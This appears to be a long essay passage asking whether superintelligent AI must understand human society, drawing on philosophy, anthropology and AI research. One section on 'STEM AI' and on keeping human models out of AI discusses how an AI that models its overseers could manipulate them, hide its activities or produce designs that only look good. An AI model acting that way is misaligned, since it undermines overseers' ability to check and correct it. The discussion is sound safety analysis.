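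This account supports half of the argument from culture. Large models do carry human culture, and they work as well as they do because of libraries, the web and a great deal of human labour. But Farrell and colleagues deny that carrying culture makes a model an agent that understands it. Humans and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They argue that large models only sample and generate text and images, with no conception of truth or falsity.

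That denial matters less for predictive understanding than for interpretive understanding. A forecast of how villagers will react to a new road can be accurate whether or not the forecaster has goals, so a cultural technology could have predictive understanding. Interpretive understanding means getting right what an act means to the people who do it, which is harder to attribute to something with no conception of truth. The contrast with agents has also become less sharp, since developers now train models by trial and error and let them take actions, observe the results and try again. Farrell and colleagues are arguing about one kind of system, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the abilities they describe.

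Farrell and Shalizi developed the account further in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They note that some of the summaries a language model forms internally may not correspond to any human concept. If so, even a model trained entirely on human writing could organise information about us in ways we would not recognise, contrary to what Wentworth's hypothesis suggests.

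### Engineering without manners

Even a system that had to inherit human knowledge might not have to inherit all of it. A proof of Pythagoras' theorem does not depend on its discoverer's customs. A company could train a system only on proofs, physics papers and circuit diagrams, and leave out novels and etiquette guides. People acquire technical and social knowledge together because children learn to mend a net and to greet an elder from the same adults, using the same talent for copying. A machine may be able to learn one without the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability at others.

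Defenders of the cultural view can reply that technical knowledge is not easily separated from the society that produced it. Medieval Norse settlers in Greenland met the Inuit and exchanged objects with them, but never adopted the harpoon. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* suggests that such a tool was probably of little use to people who didn't know the way of life it belonged to. In modern engineering, rules on how much weight a floor must carry are stricter for a dance hall than for a bedroom, and understanding why requires knowing something about dancing. To judge a drug trial, a reader should know that patients forget pills and that journals prefer positive results. Farrell and colleagues point out that science itself developed alongside coffee houses, fast mail, journals and peer review.

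It can also be hard to tell in advance which customs contain technical knowledge. Levy mentions food taboos, which often serve a practical purpose that their followers cannot explain. Henrich and Henrich found that such taboos in Fiji protect people from toxins in seafood. An engineer who removed every "superstition" from an AI's training data could also remove this knowledge.

The reply works best for knowledge that nobody has yet turned into theory. Once chemists can measure the cyanide in manioc, a cook no longer needs her grandmother's routine to make it safe, and a machine can learn the chemistry without learning about the routine. Doing mathematics requires hardly any knowledge of the people who made it, while practicing medicine requires a good deal of knowledge about people, and law can barely be separated from the people who made it. A system with human-level competence across all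 these fields would therefore know a lot about human society, but mainly about the parts connected with its work, so it could design a hospital without knowing why a family brings food to a funeral.

Much of culture is also never written down. *Children and innovation* cites an observer of the Netsilik who saw children learn only by watching and imitating. Written accounts preserve some of what they learned, but someone who had read everything published about Arctic clothing would know that the Inuit wore three layers of stockings and might still sew a parka that let in the cold. A language model can learn from such accounts, but tests show that its cultural knowledge is uneven.

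## The view that high intelligence can do without knowledge of human society

The third view starts from the difference between being able to learn and having learned. A physicist who moves to a village in Laos may not know on her first morning how to greet a monk. A year later she knows this and much else about the village, but nobody would say she has become more intelligent. If intelligence is the capacity to learn, an AI could have more of it than any person and still know nothing about human society, because it never had the evidence or had no use for the knowledge.

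On this view, language models owe their knowledge of society to their training text, and a system could be just as capable without it.

### What a high score would imply

The formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition makes this distinction precise. An agent, written π, takes turns with an environment, μ. At each turn the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a right guess wins both coins. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total that the agent can expect to collect there. The agent's intelligence is then

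Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a long irregular row of digits usually has no short program. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that agents that prefer simple explanations would score higher.

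An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. A program for a human society, with its languages, laws and past, would surely be far longer. Since the total reward in any environment is at most 1, an agent that failed completely among humans would lose at most that environment's tiny weight from its score.

Under the formula, the ability to learn also counts for more than built-in knowledge. Suppose a program describes a society completely except for 1,000 either-or customs, such as which side of the road people drive on. Specifying one set of customs takes roughly 1,000 more bits, so each version of the society has a weight about 2^1000 times smaller than that of the general description. An agent with one set built in, and no ability to learn another, does well in only one version. An agent that can watch and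 learn does well in all 2^1000 versions, whose combined weight is about that of the general description. Already knowing that the British drive on the left therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's score compared with being able to learn such customs.

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success. In another example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets a note only by saying yes, so an intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because the player had no way of knowing this. By the same standard, a newcomer who offends his hosts by breaking a rule he has never seen anyone follow shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

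Some knowledge would not help an agent even if it could get it. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that understood none of the structure would do as well as one that understood all of it. Human society would be like this for an agent whose goal did not depend on people.

The situation is different when people affect the agent's rewards. Legg and Hutter note that a very high score implies good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed, has the highest possible score. Hutter proved that its performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. If such an agent could watch people and had something to gain from them,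 it would presumably learn about them. An agent that scored almost as well as AIXI but could never learn about humans would need a peculiar flaw that affected only its ability to learn about human society.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so AIXI cannot exist and nobody can work out the exact score of a real system. The formula therefore shows only that one serious definition of intelligence requires the ability to learn about society but not knowledge of it. It doesn't show whether anyone could build a highly capable system without that knowledge, which is an engineering question.

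### From board games to proteins

AlphaZero is the clearest existing case of superhuman skill learned without human examples. It learned chess without the openings that players had been recording for centuries.

David Silver led this line of research at DeepMind. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* credits him with work on systems that surpassed the best chess, shogi and Go programs, in some cases without knowing the rules beforehand. One of these, the later MuZero, had to learn how its moves changed the game. It still played games that people had invented, and the computer registered who had won.

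This skill is extremely narrow. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a very low score, below that of a simple program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. AlphaZero, which plays three games, is only slightly broader. Board games also suit self-play unusually well, because a computer can simulate a whole game exactly, which nobody can do for a hospital or a court case. Even a game becomes harder when the program has a human partner, whose habits it has never encountered in self-play.

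Systems that do useful science are better evidence for the third view. Silver also contributed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it needed no information about the people who worked there. These systems show that some hard scientific problems can be solved without knowledge of society. But each handles a narrow kind of problem that people chose for it, and deciding which problems matter is part of general intelligence.

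### Reasons to keep people out of the machine

Some AI safety researchers want engineers to build advanced AI without human models, meaning representations of how people think, choose or behave, because they think this would make the AI safer. Their plan can work only if a system can be highly capable without knowing much about people.

One of their reasons is that people could check such a system's work more reliably. An AI might, for example, be built to design a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first test it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transport but not about what persuades people, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI that also has a detailed model of human approval may have found a design that only looks good, which could be easier to produce.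 Similarly, high marks are weaker evidence of what a pupil knows if he studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI until they like the result are also selecting for designs that please them. This selection is weaker because it happens only when the engineers change the AI, not throughout the AI's own search for a design.

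Coding mistakes are another concern, because a system with detailed information about what people want can go wrong in worse ways than one that only solves puzzles. A puzzle solver with its reward reversed would just become bad at puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward for a language model it was training on human ratings. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed a second term in the training, and the model's language stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The engineers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

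Advocates of the plan also worry about manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers could much more easily hide its activities or exploit what they overlook. If an AI was never supposed to think about people, overseers could treat any sign that it was doing so as a warning. Telling thoughts about people from thoughts about physics may be feasible, and it looks much easier than telling helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

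One critic found it far-fetched to treat modelling people as close to manipulating them. A police analyst might want to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can spend their time on those. Nobody would stop the project for fear that the program might be close to one that plans the perfect crime. The objection is fair for a simple statistical tool, but a system that makes its own plans could use the same predictions for other purposes.

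An AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The plan's proponents agree that the usual method of training language models tends to produce knowledge of people, which is why they recommend a different one.

They also concede several difficulties. The use of such an AI is not obvious. Even if it could prove any theorem or build things atom by atom, somebody would still have to work out how to use it to improve people's lives. Tasks are also hard to describe exactly, because an explicit objective usually leaves out something people care about. The usual remedy is an AI that can tell what people meant, which requires a model of them. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks, particularly those where engineers want to reproduce a human way of thinking.

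A last difficulty is that tasks carry traces of the people who set them. A transit system is built around human bodies and working hours, and even an abstract puzzle holds clues about its designer. One critic argued that practically every concept people use is implicitly human, with the possible exception of quantum field theory. The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every trace of humanity. That seems right as a matter of safety, but it weakens the case that an AI can know nothing about us, because a sufficiently good reasoner might learn a lot from such traces.

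The problem of describing tasks can also be put in terms of information. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the ways an AI could behave, so 30 bits leave about one in a billion. The most useful AI would take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, but it would then understand people very well. An AI without models of humans would have fewer bits to work with, which limits how useful it could be. This argument is strong for AI that companies could sell as a general assistant. It is weaker for a system with one well-defined technical job, and it does not rule out an intelligent system that is useful to nobody.

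### Training on science alone

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described a more specific proposal, called STEM AI, to train a system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Engineers might turn physics questions into precise mathematical problems for the system to practise on, much as AlphaZero practises Go. Supporters think that a system with superhuman ability in physics might be much easier to oversee than one that reasons about people. But they give the plan only a small chance of making the world safe, and argue mainly that it deserves more research than it gets.

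Sceptics accept that narrow systems such as AlphaFold can work without knowledge of human society, but they think it unlikely that this approach would produce good scientific reasoning in general. Without human examples, an AI would have to develop its ways of reasoning through something like a long process of evolution, which might produce methods that its overseers could not follow.

How much an AI learns about people also depends on how they give it feedback. It learns little about them if they check only its results, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the measured one. It learns more if they also judge its reasoning, because those judgments contain a lot of information about how humans think. For a physics system, this might increase the amount of human information tenfold, by one openly invented estimate. For a marketing system, it would make almost no difference, because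 the task is already about people. Checking the reasoning is also one of the main ways to keep a system safe, so developers would be reluctant to give it up.

Another objection applies the instrumental argument to STEM AI. A STEM AI only somewhat more capable than humans might remain ignorant of them, but if it had goals and became vastly more capable, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so very quickly. Supporters of STEM AI reply that they would use such a system only until it had helped them build something better.

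This seems to me the most important objection for the general question, because on this view a highly capable system could be ignorant of society but would not stay ignorant.

 Supporters could avoid it only by building a system without open-ended goals, or by cutting it off from any evidence about people.

### Learning from experience alone

Silver and others have since taken up learning without human examples for a different reason. They think human knowledge limits what AI can achieve. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), made this case in a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises it as a call for agents that learn from the consequences of their actions, build world models (internal simulations for predicting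 those consequences), and keep adapting for months or years. Silver and Sutton also predicted that experience would eventually far outgrow the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

Silver left DeepMind to lead a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to build such a system. He describes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In a Wired interview reported by Folha de Pernambuco, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pre-training and will imitate nobody. They say it will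 learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", and could rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them.

If this worked, it would be the best evidence yet for the third view. A system that reinvented mathematics and language would presumably arrive at the same prime numbers as ours, but it would have no reason to arrive at Portuguese. It could therefore be highly intelligent and still be unable to read a newspaper.

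However, an agent that learns without human data can still learn from evidence about humans. Folha de Pernambuco lists electricity grids among the areas where Silver's approach might apply. Demand on a grid rises when people cook dinner and falls when they go to bed, so an agent that learned to run one would learn something about daily life even if it had never read any text. Silver also told Wired that a superintelligence should discover new forms of government and economics. It could perhaps invent these for a population of simulated agents, but it would have to know what humans are like to devise a government that suited them.

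How much such a system learned about people would therefore depend on where it got its experience. The builders of a simulated world could leave people out. Sutton doubts that any simulation would be enough. He has founded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, the most capable agents will have to learn in the real world, where they will regularly encounter people.

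Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google would supply its computing infrastructure. *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (Exame, 2026) noted that the company had no established commercial product in April. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had hired six senior people. The company confirmed the appointments but declined to comment further. Investment on this scale shows that serious people think the method could work, but it is not evidence that broad intelligence can develop from experience alone.

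### Whether social competence has to be built in

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gives a different reason to doubt that intelligence brings social understanding. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that developers should deliberately build AI to be "normatively competent", meaning able to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what its members accept and what they punish. She thinks humans can do this in any community, at any time in history, without being given a list of its norms.

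Current methods, she argues, mostly train a model on people's preferences or on written principles. But norms differ between groups, change over time and leave many cases unclear, so a model that has learned a list of them will eventually misapply it. Her example is a model taught that drawing only white men is bad, which applies this lesson even when someone asks for German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would know better, or would ask what the pictures were for. The mistake shows that a model can follow a norm without grasping its purpose, though one image generator's error is weak evidence about more capable systems.

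Hadfield's laboratory has been testing a more deliberate approach with groups of AI agents based on language models. A newcomer joins an established group and has to discover which institutions actually guide its members' behaviour. Some newcomers have what she calls a normative module, which directs their attention to the group's institutions and to what members punish. In the simple version she described, the module was just an instruction in the prompt. The researchers are comparing these newcomers with ordinary agents, including on "silly rules", which are arbitrary rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A newcomer cannot infer such rules from what would be useful to the group.

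Her argument partly supports the third view, since she treats social competence as something developers could fail to give an otherwise capable system. But she leaves open whether agents need special processing for it, and says they may be able to figure out norms without help. If they can, the ability to learn a society's norms would come with general intelligence, and an agent would lack only the norms of groups it had not yet met.

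## The view that knowing facts about a society is not understanding it

An AI agent that learned a group's norms by watching what its members punish, like the newcomers in Hadfield's experiments, could stay out of trouble. According to the fourth view, it might still not understand the group. It could know that people refuse a gift twice, and even predict the exceptions, without knowing whether they refuse out of modesty or to spare a poor giver. People who hold this view doubt that more observation of the same kind would help. They think that what an act is depends on ideas its performers share, and that nobody, however intelligent, can infer those ideas from outward behaviour.

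Most of the arguments are older than language models, and their authors disagree about what an interpreter needs. Some writers require little more than a grasp of the shared language, while others require a human body or upbringing.

### Prayers, votes and winks

The British philosopher Peter Winch, building on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules, argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that rules need a social setting. He imagines a man who writes 1 3 5 7 on a blackboard and asks a friend to continue the series. The friend writes 9 11 13 15, but the man rejects this and gives a different continuation, and he does the same each time the friend tries again. Since any string of numbers fits some formula, the friend can't prove from the figures alone that the man has no mathematical rule. But he can eventually say, with good reason, that the man isn't doing mathematics and is only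 contradicting him. Winch concluded that someone follows a rule only if he could get it wrong, and that he could get it wrong only if other people could in principle recognise the mistake.

Physicists use the standards of physics to decide whether two events are of the same kind, but whether two people are both praying depends on the standards of their religion. Winch's example is the Gospel parable in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men while a tax collector asks for mercy. A scholar with a recording of the two men speaking in the temple would still have to know what counts as prayer in their religion to tell whether the Pharisee was really praying.

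Winch also remarked that a person could know the statistical probabilities of all the words in Chinese without understanding Chinese, or even realising that it was a language. By this standard, a language model's skill at predicting words does not prove that it understands them. Successful training does not prove it either. In Winch's view, a dog that learns to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its owner gives a command has acquired a habit, whereas a person who learns a rule knows what would count as continuing to follow it correctly. Developers reward models for good answers, which resembles the dog's training. But unlike the dog, a model can also state a rule, apply it to new cases and often find its own mistake when someone queries an answer. Winch's argument therefore sets a standard that a machine would have to meet, but does not show that no machine could meet it.

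Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that the meanings needed to understand a society lie in its shared practices rather than in individual minds. Raising a hand or marking a piece of paper counts as a vote only in a community that distinguishes a free choice from a forced one and treats the total as a decision. A pollster who recorded every resident's opinion of every candidate would still take this practice for granted. Taylor contrasts Western bargaining with decisions in a traditional Japanese village, where people highly value unanimity and would see a split into two openly opposed parties as a breakdown. An AI that classified meetings by visible features, such as proposals, discussion and agreement, might wrongly label the village meeting a negotiation.

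Taylor also thought that exact long-range forecasts of societies were impossible. He argued that people's ideas about themselves are part of what they are, so when they come to describe their lives in new terms, they begin to do new things. A forecaster would therefore need concepts that nobody has formed yet. That limit would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a historian. But his account also favours machines in one way, because he held that the vocabulary of a practice helps to make the practice what it is, and language models learn from that vocabulary.

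In *Thick Description* (1973), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made a similar point with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink, and might practise the parody at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. To tell them apart, an observer has to know of a code in which contracting an eyelid sends a secret message, and then work out who is using it, on whom and for what.

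However, Geertz didn't think interpreters had to take part in the life of the people they studied. He wrote that he was trying neither to become a native nor to mimic one, and in a later essay he compared understanding other people to grasping a proverb or seeing a joke. He regarded culture as public, since people can share a code only if they display it to one another. A machine that observed enough winks, along with the reactions of people who understood them and people who didn't, would have the kind of evidence Geertz used.

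### A joke from the 1730s

Historians interpret societies they don't belong to, which is an obvious problem for the view that an interpreter must be a member. In *The Great Cat Massacre* (1984), Robert Darnton tried to explain why workers in a Paris printing shop in the late 1730s found it funny to round up the neighbourhood's cats, put them through a mock trial and hang them. The workers were still laughing about it long afterwards. Darnton worked from a written account by a man who had been an apprentice there. The apprentices slept badly and ate scraps, while the master's wife adored her cat. Parisians of the time also associated cats with witchcraft and with cheated husbands. By killing her cat, the workers could insult the master, his wife and their marriage without saying anything punishable.

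The historian Roger Chartier objected that Darnton moved too freely from one written story to the meaning of the event, so Darnton's explanation is not secure. But it makes sense of behaviour that otherwise looks merely cruel, and he reached it from documents about two and a half centuries after the event.

*Truth and Method* (1960), by the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, gives an account of how people can understand the past. Gadamer held that everyone who interprets the past does so from their own place in history. Readers bring to a text what he called prejudices, judgments made in advance that come mostly from the tradition they grew up in. He thought these were necessary because a reader with no expectations would have no questions to ask. As the text confirms some prejudices and contradicts others, the reader's outlook widens to include the author's concerns, which Gadamer called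 a fusion of horizons. One of his models was a judge who understands an old statute by working out what it requires in a new case.

If Gadamer is right, no amount of intelligence could produce a final account of the French Revolution, because later readers will keep bringing new concerns to it. It is also unclear what an AI's own place in history would be. A language model takes its assumptions from earlier writing, and some researchers train models only on old texts to see whether they can write from the perspective of a past period. But an ordinary model has absorbed the assumptions of thousands of traditions at once. The reader Gadamer describes also has something at stake, because an old book might convince him that he is living badly.

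Darnton's example suggests that an interpreter need not have belonged to the society he studies, though he may need to have belonged to some human society. Darnton never lived under Louis XV, but he had been a child, had presumably worked for somebody and had laughed at jokes at other people's expense. Every historian meets this weaker requirement, but probably no existing machine does.

### Chairs, gifts and coconuts

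The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned arguments of this kind against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when many researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as rules. Such a rule usually has exceptions, so a computer needs further rules for when the first one applies, and those have exceptions too. People escape this regress because at some point they rely on skill instead of another rule. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus took an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Someone who receives a present should give one in return, but giving an identical present, or giving one immediately, amounts to refusing the first. How long to wait and how different the return gift should be depend on the occasion, and people who grew up with the custom usually get both right without consulting a rule.

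Dreyfus thought that such skills depended on having a body and needs like ours. A chair, for example, is something to sit on for creatures that get tired and can bend at the knee. The sociologist Harry Collins argued with him about this from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. In *Interactional Imogen* (2020), Collins recalls that Dreyfus thought nobody could understand a practice without being a virtuoso at it.

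The regress is a strong argument against rulebooks but a weaker one against neural networks, which adjust to examples without anyone writing rules. Dreyfus replied in the 1992 introduction that a network would generalize from examples as people do only if it shared their sense of which things are alike. His record on chess is a reason to be cautious about such replies. According to Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. He argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole and that no computer could search far enough ahead to compete. Computers won by searching only a little further than before. So a correct account of how people do something may not show that a machine can't do it another way.

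Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed a different argument at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send congratulations, because it has seen people respond to news that way. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

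Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to convey with them, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language (its marks or sounds) cannot learn meaning, because it encounters only one side of that relation.

The octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a similar plea for help with a bear and got useless replies, but current models can give sensible advice. These models have many accounts of bears to draw on, and many also learn from images, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. But good advice doesn't refute the argument as a claim about what "understanding" means, because a system could produce it from patterns alone.

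The argument is also less persuasive for social life than for coconuts. Promises, verdicts and wills, unlike coconuts, consist largely of words, and so does much of the evidence about whether people kept, obeyed or contested them. A machine with only text would have the actual wording of millions of contracts, whereas it would have only second-hand reports of coconuts.

### Talking physics without doing physics

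Collins agrees with Dreyfus that computers lack something, but he thinks they lack membership of a society rather than a body. In an interview for BCS's *Artifictional intelligence*, he said that human intelligence is essentially collective and that the brain is the wrong place to look for it. His book *Artifictional intelligence* (Collins, 2018) argued that people who expected computers to make humans obsolete were getting ahead of themselves. Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* quotes the book's two main theses. The first is that a computer would have to be completely embedded in ordinary human society before it could speak a human language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and fully match human intelligence. (In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart.) The second is that incremental progress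 with current techniques won't embed computers in society this way. By 2024 Collins accepted that language models are brilliant at writing fluent English, so the first thesis now depends on the severe test and on human-like intelligence.

Collins's work with Robert Evans makes the demand for embedding easier to meet. Drawing on Winch, Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community needs both talk and practice, because its language grows out of what its members do. But they argue that an individual can acquire a complete understanding of the practice from the talk alone, and they call this interactional expertise. Someone who spent enough time with cyclists could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without being able to ride one. An early example was Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally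 disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for their argument, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

Collins then tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists, but he couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment. Collins (2016) reports two tests in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. In the first, a physicist asked Collins and a specialist seven technical questions. Nine other specialists read the unlabelled answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two took Collins for the real physicist. The test was fairly gentle, since the organisers banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones and edited the dialogues to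 remove obvious signs of style.

The second test used eight questions suited to the physics of 2015. Four specialists and two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field marked the answers, giving each between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Mark from specialists | Mark from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
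| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The evidence is modest, because the test covered only one person's expertise and Collins ran it himself. But it suggests that long immersion in a group's talk can teach an outsider more about its work than a career in a neighbouring area of physics. As the right-hand column shows, markers who didn't know the field couldn't tell the experts from the rest, so people who judge a chatbot's grasp of an unfamiliar society by how it sounds may be misled too.

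Collins's knowledge had also begun to go out of date, because he was attending only about one meeting a year. When he marked the answers himself, he thought the specialists were wrong about the reasons for building a detector underground. He was relying on an answer that had been correct ten years earlier. A language model's knowledge goes out of date in the same way after the date when its training data stop.

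Others have tested the idea on blind and sighted people. According to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment by Collins and his co-workers found that blind people imitated the sighted better than sighted people imitated the blind. This fits the theory, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time with the blind. But some participants had played more than one role, and the original analysis treated their contributions as independent. In the 2021 study, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group, and different people judged the transcripts. Arsal and colleagues also concluded that people can acquire a group's unspoken knowledge through immersion. A critic in American Scientist called some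 of Collins and Evans's experiments "rather strange" because they treat normal abilities, such as seeing colours, as forms of expertise.

If Collins and Evans are right, a machine needs people's talk to understand what they do, not a human body or a job in a laboratory. Language models have been exposed to more of that talk than any sociologist, though mostly in writing.

### Goats after the apocalypse

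Collins answers that the written part is not enough. Scientists settle many judgments in conversation, within small groups that outsiders rarely enter. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, claimed in a paper that the waves he had reported years before were correlated with bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, he found that only he had read it. They knew from one another that Weber had lost his credibility. The paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

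In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models can do well on settled knowledge but not on knowledge that people are still forming. They accept that better designs and training help, but they think many sudden improvements happen because people have written down the answers. In their view, the intelligence is in the humans, much as it is in Farrell and colleagues' account of large models as cultural technologies.

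Collins and Thorne tested this with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One box hides a car, and the other two each hide a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. Collins and Thorne gave it to 20 models in late April 2025, and all 20 recommended swapping. All ten people whose answers they counted raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, which several pointed out could provide milk or meat.

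The comparison behind this striking contrast was uneven. Collins and Thorne had 14 human replies but discarded two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The prompt also mentioned Monty Hall by name, which encourages the standard answer. More importantly, none of the remaining ten people had lived through an apocalypse. They must have relied on stories and general knowledge of what people need to survive, both of which are plentiful in the models' training text. So it is hard to blame the models' failure on a lack of participation.

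A more likely cause is what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing, in which a famous puzzle influences a model so strongly that it overlooks a changed detail. In one case they cite, someone gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box with a radioactive isotope. The model still gave the cat a 50 per cent chance of being alive.

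In 2023 ChatGPT recommended swapping even when the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the mistake online or developers had corrected it by hand. Collins then tried solid doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly, which he and Thorne call a puzzle. The result is awkward for their explanation because probably no one had published that version, so the model seems to have applied what it had learned to a new case. Collins and Thorne also expect models to solve the apocalypse problem once their paper has circulated, so only unpublished questions can properly test their view.

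A related paper, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the sources of the models' information.

### Membership and consciousness

Collins also speculates that a child gets its first idea of truth from hearing the same few people call the same objects by the same names. School and specialised training later build on this. A language model starts with reading, at roughly the stage a child reaches well into its school years, and it encounters opinions from across the internet all at once. Developers then use human ratings to correct its answers, which Collins regards as an attempt to supply an upbringing afterwards.

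To show that this argument is not about consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet in place of a family. The baby would be as conscious as any other, but he thinks it would form no stable picture of the world because it would lack participation, in the sense of growing up among people who correct it.

Most of the other writers' claims are also not about consciousness. Winch's rules depend on correction by other people, Geertz's codes are public, and Gadamer's interpreter has to belong to a tradition. Dreyfus requires practical skill in a body like ours, and Bender and Koller require a connection between words and the world. Winch comes closer to a claim about experience when he adds that a historian of religion must have some religious feeling. Taylor does too in *The Concept of a Person* (1985), where he argues that people differ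 from machines because things matter to them. The American philosopher John Searle defends the claim about consciousness most clearly. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that no state of a system is genuinely about anything unless it is the kind of state that could be conscious.

If understanding requires consciousness, nothing a machine said could settle whether it understood the cat massacre, even if its explanation was perfect. Interpretive understanding, defined as the ability to say correctly what an act means to those who do it, doesn't require consciousness. If understanding requires participation, engineers could try to provide it. Collins suggests bringing up a machine in an ordinary family, as researchers did when they tried to teach human language to the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The apes didn't get very far, but Collins thinks computers are more promising.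 The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child does, and he no longer thinks this is beyond future technology.

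## Can customs be worked out without observing them?

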